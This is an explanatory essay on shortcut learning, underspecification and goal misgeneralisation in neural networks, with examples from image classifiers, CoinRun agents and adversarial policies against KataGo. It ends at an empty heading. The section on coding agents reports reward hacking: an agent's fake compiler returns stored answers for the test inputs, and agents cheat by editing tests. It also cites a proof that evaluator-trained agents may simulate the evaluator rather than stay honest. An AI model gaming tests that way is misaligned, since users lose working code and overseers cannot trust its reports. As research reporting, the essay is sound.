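# What makes a trained network implement the intended task rather than a correlate

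## Two tasks that give the same answers in training

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. The examples often fit more than one task. Suppose every square in a set of training pictures is red and every circle is green. A network that sorts these pictures without a mistake may be sorting them by shape or by colour, and its answers on them are the same either way. What would make it true that the network carries out one task and not the other? This question belongs partly to machine learning and partly to the philosophy of computation, which has asked since the 1960s what it takes for a physical thing, such as a laptop or a brain, to perform one particular computation.

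### How training sets the weights

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Its units, called "neurons" by a loose analogy with brain cells, are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by the weight on its connection, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds a deep network by composing shallow ones, so the network is one long formula that turns input numbers into output numbers.

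A network's developers supply examples and a way of scoring its outputs, but they don't set the weights by hand or choose what the inner layers respond to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces or whole objects, and training finds these features without human help. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Each example pairs an input with the correct output, called its label. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent computes which small change to all the weights at once would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many times. Rothschild argues that the same procedure trains systems that look quite different. A language model learns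 to predict a word from the words around it, with the actual word as the label, and a game-playing program learns to predict how promising a position is.

The training distribution is the kinds of input that training examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. An input is off-distribution if its kind is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. The intended task is the function from inputs to outputs that the developers want the network to compute. A correlate is a different function that gives the same outputs as the intended task on all or nearly all training examples. The term can also refer to the feature that this function depends on.

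### A network for shape and colour

The example of squares and circles can be simplified enough to work by hand. Let s be the shape, +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be the colour, +1 for red and −1 for green. The network receives the pair (s, 2c). The factor 2 makes colour the stronger signal, as it would be if colour filled the picture and shape appeared only as an outline. The makers want the network to report the shape, s. In training, s always equals c.

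The network is a logistic classifier, equivalent to a single neuron. It has two weights, a and b, and computes the score z = as + 2bc. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative, and the probability that the answer is +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For an example with label y, the loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is small when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude.

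The model starts training with zero weights. Since shape and colour agree, every training input is either (1, 2) with label +1 or (−1, −2) with label −1. Multiplying the input by its label gives (1, 2) in both cases. This product fixes the direction of the gradient, so every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. After any number of steps, the weights equal k(1, 2) for some positive k, and the score is k(s + 4c). Colour affects the score four times as much as shape because its weight grew twice as fast and multiplies an input twice as large.

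With a step size of 1, k reaches 0.5 after one step and about 0.58 after two. The network then assigns a probability of about 95% to the right answer on every training input. The results for the four possible inputs are as follows.

| Input | s | c | Occurs in training | Score | Network's answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | yes | 5k | +1 | +1 |
| Green circle | −1 | −1 | yes | −5k | −1 | −1 |
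| Green square | +1 | −1 | no | −3k | −1 | +1 |
| Red circle | −1 | +1 | no | 3k | +1 | −1 |

The network answers by colour on both mismatched inputs, and further training only makes it more confident, because k keeps growing. Shape also affects the score, but not enough to change the answer. Changing a red square to a red circle lowers the score from 5k to 3k.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the example here, the two features are equally predictive and colour is more available. This example depends on a perfect correlation between the features. In the paper's experiments, where the features sometimes disagreed, linear classifiers like this one were relatively unbiased,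 unlike networks with a nonlinear hidden layer. If one training picture in ten in our example had mismatched features and the correct label, the first step would still favour colour, but long training would shrink colour's share of the score towards zero.

That repair can fail when the inputs contain anything else the network can use to fit the training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on inputs of 300 numbers: a misleading feature multiplied by ten, the correct answer itself, and 298 numbers of random noise. The misleading feature matched the label in about nine training examples out of ten. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right, but it got fewer than 40% right on new examples where the misleading feature matched the label only one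 time in ten. It had used the misleading feature for the majority and memorised the exceptions by their noise, even though the correct answer was one of its inputs. A shortcut is a correlate that a network has come to rely on and that fails once the correlation breaks.

### Why a good score in training cannot decide

A second network has the same neuron, data and step size as the first but starts from the weights (6, −3). Its score at the start is 6s − 6c, which is zero on every training input, as it is for the first network. The gradients are therefore the same too, and they stay the same, so at every step the two networks have equal losses and give equal probabilities on every training example. After 1,000 steps the first has weights of about (1.7, 3.4) and the second about (7.7, 0.4). The second network's score is then roughly 7.7s + 0.8c, so it answers by shape and disagrees with the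 first network about every green square. Further training would eventually make it answer by colour as well, after something like a hundred million steps.

Testing on fresh examples from the same distribution does not help, because they contain no green squares either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave this condition its name. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, and the paper documents such predictors behaving very differently in use, in fields from medical imaging to genomics. Researchers can also create the condition on purpose, as they did for *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), by training many small models to classify strings of brackets. The models could learn to check whether opening and closing brackets were equal in number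 or whether they nested properly, and every training string satisfied both rules or neither. Telling which rule a model has learned requires testing it on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but does not nest properly.

A classical result in learning theory from the 1980s guarantees that if a rule comes from a suitably limited class and fits enough examples, it will very probably be right on nearly all further inputs *from the same distribution*. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) extends this to new distributions, for rules that depend on only a few features of the input. The new distribution may differ from the old in any other way as long as the features used by the learned rule or by the correct one keep their joint distribution. For the first network those features are shape and colour, and a green square changes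 how they occur together, so the guarantee does not cover the case where it is needed.

Simplicity is one possible way to choose between the two tasks, and Aaronson and colleagues put some weight on it. They compare the problem to Nelson Goodman's 1946 riddle about "grue", a word for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. All the evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue. They reply that the grue hypothesis needs two features, the kind of stone and the date, while the green hypothesis needs one. This works against grue, but it can't decide between "report the shape" and "report the colour", since each needs exactly one feature. Simplicity can even favour the wrong rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a training set of graphs, networks of points and lines, in which each positive example is a single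 ring with two marked points opposite each other, and each negative example is a pair of separate rings with one marked point in each. A very short rule, "are the marked points connected?", fits every example but fails as soon as the pattern changes.

An input, or a pair of inputs, on which the candidates conflict can separate them. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a measure using such pairs. If two pictures have the same shape but different colours, the correct answers agree and the first network's answers differ, so the pair scores 0 − 1 = −1. If they have the same colour but different shapes, the correct answers differ and the network's agree, so the pair scores 1 − 0 = +1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of pair, which here is 1, the highest possible value.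 The training distribution contains no pairs of either kind, so the bias is undefined there.

More is at stake when the label is somebody's judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded by an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator rather than to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

### Function, procedure and purpose

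The question "What is the network doing?" combines three questions. One is which function the network computes, meaning which output it gives for each possible input, including untried ones. The first network has only four possible inputs, and arithmetic shows that its answer equals c for all of them. If a network takes photographs as input, no one can list all the possible inputs, so tests only partly determine which function it computes.

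A further question is which procedure the network uses to get from input to output. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses a table that sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. Doubling a number and then adding two, 2x + 2, produces this table, and so does adding one and then doubling, 2(x + 1). Given 3, the first procedure computes 6 and then 8, while the second computes 4 and then 8. Because the two procedures give the same output for every input, they cannot be distinguished by inputs and outputs alone. A common proposal is to look inside the network for a part that corresponds to the intermediate step. Morrison doubts that most networks have such parts and looks at learning speed instead. Of two small networks that had learned this table from different starting weights, one then learned 4x + 4 faster and the other learned 4x + 2 faster. Morrison takes this to rule out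 2x + 2 as the first network's procedure and 2(x + 1) as the second's.

The same gap exists between shape and colour. A network with weights (0, 2.5) has the score 5c, so it does not use shape. It gives the same answers as the first network on all four inputs, even though the first network always includes shape in its sum.

Finally, the task a network is supposed to compute depends on what its makers wanted, which neither its weights nor its training examples contain. The first network's answer for a green square is a mistake only because its makers wanted it to detect shape. If they had wanted it to detect red things, they could have used the same pictures and labels and got the same network, and it would have been perfect.

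### The problem of implementation

Mathematicians define computations as abstract objects. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, is a set of rules for rewriting symbols on a tape. Unlike a laptop, it has no weight or temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the name "the problem of computational implementation" for the question of how a concrete system can perform a computation that an abstract formalism defines. Implementation is the relation between a system and a computation it carries out.

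A trained network involves two implementation relations. A chip implements the network's arithmetic, which engineers understand well. It is harder to determine whether that arithmetic in turn implements some simpler computation, such as "find the shape and report it". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats this second relation as one between two mathematical models, a detailed one and a simple one. It also holds that a computational model must have inner variables on which one could intervene, as well as inputs and outputs. On that view, a network implements an intended task only if it carries out some procedure for it, and an account of implementation has to specify when it does.

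Philosophers have offered four main kinds of account of physical computation. On the simple mapping account, a system performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. Counterfactual and causal accounts also require either that the pairing hold for what the system would have done from other states or that earlier physical states cause later ones. Semantic accounts count a state as computational only if it represents something. Mechanistic accounts require a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing inputs according to a rule, so the mechanism can malfunction and get its own computation wrong.

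## Shortcut learning: networks that rely on a correlate

Like the small colour-reading network, networks of practical size often score well in training and on new examples of the same kind, then fail when a correlation they rely on no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered such failures from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argued that many of them are symptoms of one problem.

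### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

The paper sorts the rules a network might follow by how well they perform on three sets of inputs: the training examples, fresh examples from the training distribution, and off-distribution inputs that break the correlation. It demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star is in the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. The table gives one rule of each kind.

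| Rule | Training pictures | Fresh pictures, same layout | Pictures with the layout broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall each training picture and its label | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

A plain three-layer network learned to classify stars and moons by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they could appear anywhere. People would normally classify them by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues remark that a network could not infer this from the training pictures.

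Passing the last test is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because a test exposes only the shortcuts whose correlation it breaks. The moons were smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels also works on the training pictures, and it would still work if the experimenters moved the objects without resizing them. The sorting is also based only on answers, so it concerns which function a network computes, not how the network computes it.

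### Textures, tags and hospital markers

A photograph of an object usually shows both its shape and its texture. To test which of the two people and networks rely on, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to make 1,280 pictures that gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They asked people and four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

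Texture is a strong cue to the label on ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to hold an object's outline, had the right label among its top five for 70% of the photographs. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. After training on the repainted pictures, the patch network reached only 10% on such pictures, while a new ResNet-50 classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time in the conflict test. Since the architecture was the same as before, the earlier reliance on texture must have come largely from the training examples.

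*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a much cruder cue, a source tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures in a competition dataset of about 10,000 photographs. The researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an image-recognition method that does not use a deep network. Both recognized horses very well. The researchers then divided each classifier's score for a picture among the picture's pixels and drew the result as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector heatmap highlighted the corner with the tag. Cutting off the tag weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" classification, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

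*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the pictures were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright mark, and that neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed this for years. The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was reading the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it.

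The Fisher-vector classifier used more than the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps by similarity and found four patterns: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. A classifier may therefore rely on a shortcut for some inputs and on something close to the intended feature for others, so it can be wrong to look for a single rule that it follows. The neural network also had a shortcut, for aeroplanes rather than horses. It recognised them partly by the strips that software had added to make the pictures square, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

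Such shortcuts matter more in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks from the same kind of data: 408 X-rays of infected patients, taken from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American institution. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore correlated perfectly with the disease. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

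To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. X-rays often have a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping these letters between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient moved the predictions in the expected direction, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, to imitate how the infected patients had been positioned, also raised the predicted odds of disease.

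They also found that the difference in patient positioning existed in the Spanish data, so the half of the performance that remained there may have come from a shortcut too. A network that relied on positioning would pass the outside test without using any information from the lungs. Failure on new data is good evidence of a shortcut, but success is much weaker evidence that a network performs the intended task, because the new hospital's data may contain the same correlations as the old one's.

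### Word overlap in language inference

Language models of the same years had similar trouble with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule is right that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives "yes" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply the second.

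In the standard training set, the researchers counted 2,158 examples that fitted the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. More than half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could handle them by learning an extra rule about "not". The researchers then wrote templates that generated 30,000 new sentence pairs. On half of these, word overlap or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On the misleading half of the new pairs, the four models tested mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had simply swapped places. People could do the task, with linguists scoring 97% on a sample and online workers 76%.

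Adding 30,000 examples built from the same templates to the training set, an increase of about 8%, largely fixed the problem. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types that the researchers had left out of the added examples. When they left out some passive sentences, BERT got 0% on passives where the right answer was "yes". It had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, answering "no" to passives, because every passive in the added examples had that answer.

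Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like these that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains its performance well enough, a rule they adapt from animal psychology. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle what to conclude in the common case where a network contains both the intended feature and the shortcut.

### Why training favours some features

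The usual training procedure does not penalise shortcuts as such. It gives weight to any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not a person would regard that feature as part of the task. Geirhos and colleagues name four factors that determine which of several adequate features a network learns to use.

A network's architecture makes some features hard to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. The training data determine which features are predictive. More data of the same kind rarely help, because cows appear on grass in large datasets as well as in small ones.

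The loss function matters because learning slows down once any feature gives good answers. In the shape-and-colour network, the gradient on both weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(yz)), which starts at 0.5. After two steps, the score has reached about 2.9, mostly because of colour, and this factor has fallen to about 0.05. The shape weight then gets about a tenth of its initial gradient, even though shape still contributes little to the score. Gradient descent itself also favours simple functions, and large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share.

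"Simple" has to mean simple for the network in question. Texture is easy for a network that starts from small patches, while people find shape so natural that they may not notice texture as an alternative. The explanation could therefore become circular, if we call a feature easy because the network learned it. One way to avoid this is to measure a feature's availability separately from its predictivity.

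### Intended features that the network does not use

BERT's failures on swapped subjects and objects are puzzling because other tests had shown that it could tell the two apart. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model probably had the grammatical information, but that its training had not taught it how to apply that information to inference.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on images. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. An ordinary network got 98.1% right on average, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training, but only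 74.9% on its worst combination. The researchers then froze the earlier layers, which extract features, and trained a new last layer, which weights those features, on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%.

In a more extreme version, the training pictures included no mismatches. The network got 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. So it could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them. The researchers also found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its separate scores for bird and background, much as in the shape-and-colour network.

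The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the intended feature there. Another experiment used networks without this pretraining. Each picture had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and the intended feature, which was harder to classify, in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst mismatched group. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half accurately if it contained another digit or a piece of clothing. If it contained a photograph of a car or truck, which are much harder to tell apart than 0 and 1, recovery failed when the correlation was perfect but worked well when it was 99%.

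Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures raised its bias toward shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. The method could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained networks remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

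The repair also requires someone who knows which feature is intended and can assemble a balanced set of examples. Replacing the last layer also produces a new network. The old one contained enough information about birds to do the task, but it still gave the answer that matched the background on many mismatched pictures. An internal state that tracks the intended feature is therefore not enough to make a network carry out the intended task, because the state must also affect the output in the right way.

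### Predictive features that people cannot see

Grass, hospital letters and copyright tags are plainly mere correlates of cows, infections and horses. Adversarial examples are harder to judge. They are inputs that someone has altered very slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that these inputs exploit real patterns in the data, whereas the common view had been that they exploit a defect in the network.

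They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input. The proposal is about features that are useful but not robustly useful.

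To test whether such features exist, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and changed each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled the photograph with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat", so the whole training set appears mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes were just noise, the networks should have done no better than chance, about 10%. When the researchers picked the new classes at random, the networks classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly.

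To test whether a trace of the visible features had leaked into the new labels, the researchers ran another version in which they replaced each class with a fixed other class, so that visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The networks still scored 43.7% on ordinary photographs. A network that had learned from the visible features would have scored below chance, so the invisible features must be predictive on their own.

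Researchers disagree about how much this proves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, which would make them less strange than they sound. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, as well as classify accurately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use no feature of the data and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. None of these papers overturns the result with the fixed swap of classes.

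The result shows that a correlate can be truly predictive rather than an accident of the sample, so predictive power doesn't distinguish it from the intended feature. The invisible features in CIFAR-10 still predict the label on new photographs, and fail only when someone tampers with the picture. As with the green square, whether the network is then wrong depends on what its makers wanted, which may have been the label a person would give or only good predictions on unaltered photographs.

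*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the same difficulty in science. A network trained on a vast and poorly understood dataset may succeed by using features that generalise well but that humans don't yet have concepts for. An investigator who found such a feature inside the network could easily mistake it for a shortcut.

### An agent that runs past the coin

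In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

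Raw scores can make this look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to measure how often a coin is collected in passing. A little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

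It is natural to say that the agent *pursues* the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues give this a definition. Suppose an agent takes a path τ through its environment. One hypothesis is that it is seeking some reward R; the other is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed policy d without any goal. Averaging over the possible rewards and the possible devices, with prior weights η, gives the probability of the path under each hypothesis:

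p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which kept heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

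So pursuing a correlate involves more than computing one. A classifier that relies on colour simply mislabels a green square, but the CoinRun agent reaches the same wrong place in every level by taking different actions in each. Its skills carry over to new levels but serve a goal its makers didn't intend, which is why Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence. Still, the agent's network is a function from screen images to actions, and "pursuit" describes a pattern in that function. The definition depends only on the agent's paths, so it doesn't settle whether anything inside the network represents the end of the level. The authors also acknowledge that it is impractical to calculate outside small environments.

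It can be as hard to tell which correlate an agent pursues as whether it pursues the intended goal. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the agent's behavior in the coin experiment equally well. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's behavior and the critic's estimates therefore followed different correlates of the coin, even though both came from the same training run.

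Other experiments in the same paper tested different kinds of correlate. Agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze were later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem, matching colour over shape, 89% of the time. In another maze, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. After training where keys were scarce, they were tested where keys were plentiful. They went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Keys are probably easier to learn from because they are more frequent than rewards and come before them.

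### Large models and coding agents

Most of the experiments so far used systems from 2018 to 2022 that had learned a single task from labelled examples or rewards. Current large models train on enormous and varied data and take their instructions in words, but they still learn shortcuts. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test that pairs normal images with misleading ones, reports that shortcuts remain hard to reduce in models that answer questions about pictures if their training supplies correct answers without reasons. *SPELUNKA* (2026) adds that earlier detection methods look for groups of inputs on which a model does badly at a defined task. A general-purpose model may have no such task to be tested on, and nobody knows in advance all the correlations it has absorbed.

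The intended task is easier to identify for coding agents, which write and revise software with little supervision, because the user writes it out. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench*, ranging from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test used all three in one query. They measured the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

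All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though none had a gap of zero. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points. Longer searches for a better program did not reliably close the gap.

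Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose, but this claims too much because incompetence can also produce the gap. An agent that tries to build a whole database and fails to make the parts work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. We would also expect ordinary incompetence to produce both main trends, with model strength and with program size. Some cases are clearly reward hacking. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately made cheating easy by letting agents see the test cases and edit the test files. They observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear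 cases, and hidden tests added little.

The coding agents had the specification, whereas nothing told the star-and-moon network that shape was the intended feature, so missing information about the intended task explains much less of the agents' behaviour. In the older results the correlate was in the training data, but here the visible tests supply it while the agent is working, and the agent writes a program that passes them without doing the task. Because that program is ordinary code, anyone who reads the fake compiler can see how it gets its answers, while reading the weights of a ResNet-50 does not show this.

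## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Exact rules determine who wins at Go, a two-player board game, whereas most of the picture and language tests relied on human judgement to settle which answers were right. Go programs have outplayed the best humans since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yet KataGo, the strongest freely available program, lost almost every game against an opponent that beginners can beat, so exact rules and superhuman play may not be enough to ensure that a program carries out the intended task.

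### Capture, life and death

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, with a few bonus points added to White's score because White moves second.

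A group is alive if its owner can prevent its capture, and dead otherwise. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The attacker would have to fill both to capture it, but can't safely place a stone in either one while the other is open. If two neighbouring opposing groups each have fewer than two eyes, each player races to fill the other's liberties first. A player who overcounts liberties may leave a group undefended when it is about to die.

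### How KataGo learns and searches

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes KataGo as a neural network combined with a search. The network takes the board and the rules as input. Its two main outputs are a probability for each move, from the policy head, and an estimate of the chance of winning, from the value head. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and the number of positions it examines is called the number of visits.

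To add a position, the search starts at the current board and walks down the tree. When it is KataGo's turn at a position x, the walk continues to the next position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V(c) is the average of the value estimates for c and everything examined after it, and π(c) is the policy head's probability for the move to c. S is the number of positions examined from a given point onward, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turn, the walk takes the move that looks worst for KataGo, with a similar allowance for exploration. KataGo then favours the move the search has examined most.

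KataGo learns by self-play, playing both sides of its training games. The policy head learns to imitate the search's choices, which are usually better than its own, and the value head learns to predict which side won. The improved network then plays new games. By 2022 the program had learned from about 57 million games. Wang and colleagues estimate that that year's network played like a weak professional without search and, with a search of more than about 128 visits, better than any human.

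### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. At first the adversary would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started with an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved on to a later version or gave KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

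The adversary, which used 600 visits, won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. In matches of 50 games, it won 82% against KataGo with a million visits and 72% against KataGo with ten million, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

Even so, it is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

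In a typical game, the adversary plays badly from the start and places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of connected stones, while the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

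People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a professional would practically never lose to anyone. The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally have no chance against either program.

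Even ten million visits may not be enough to find one saving move. Suppose α is 1 and the network gives a move elsewhere on the board a probability of 0.9 and a value of 0.99, and gives the saving move a probability of 0.01 and a value of 0.97. If these values stayed fixed, the formula would give the saving move about 34 of the first 10,000 visits and only about 1,560 of the first ten million. The search can also discover the danger by following the move elsewhere, but only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the ring's capture.

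More search does help. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions where KataGo had made its losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. The adversary partly compensated by setting traps that took longer to play out. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used the weaker search, and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million visits. In five positions from games played with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

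### Defences that stop only the old attack

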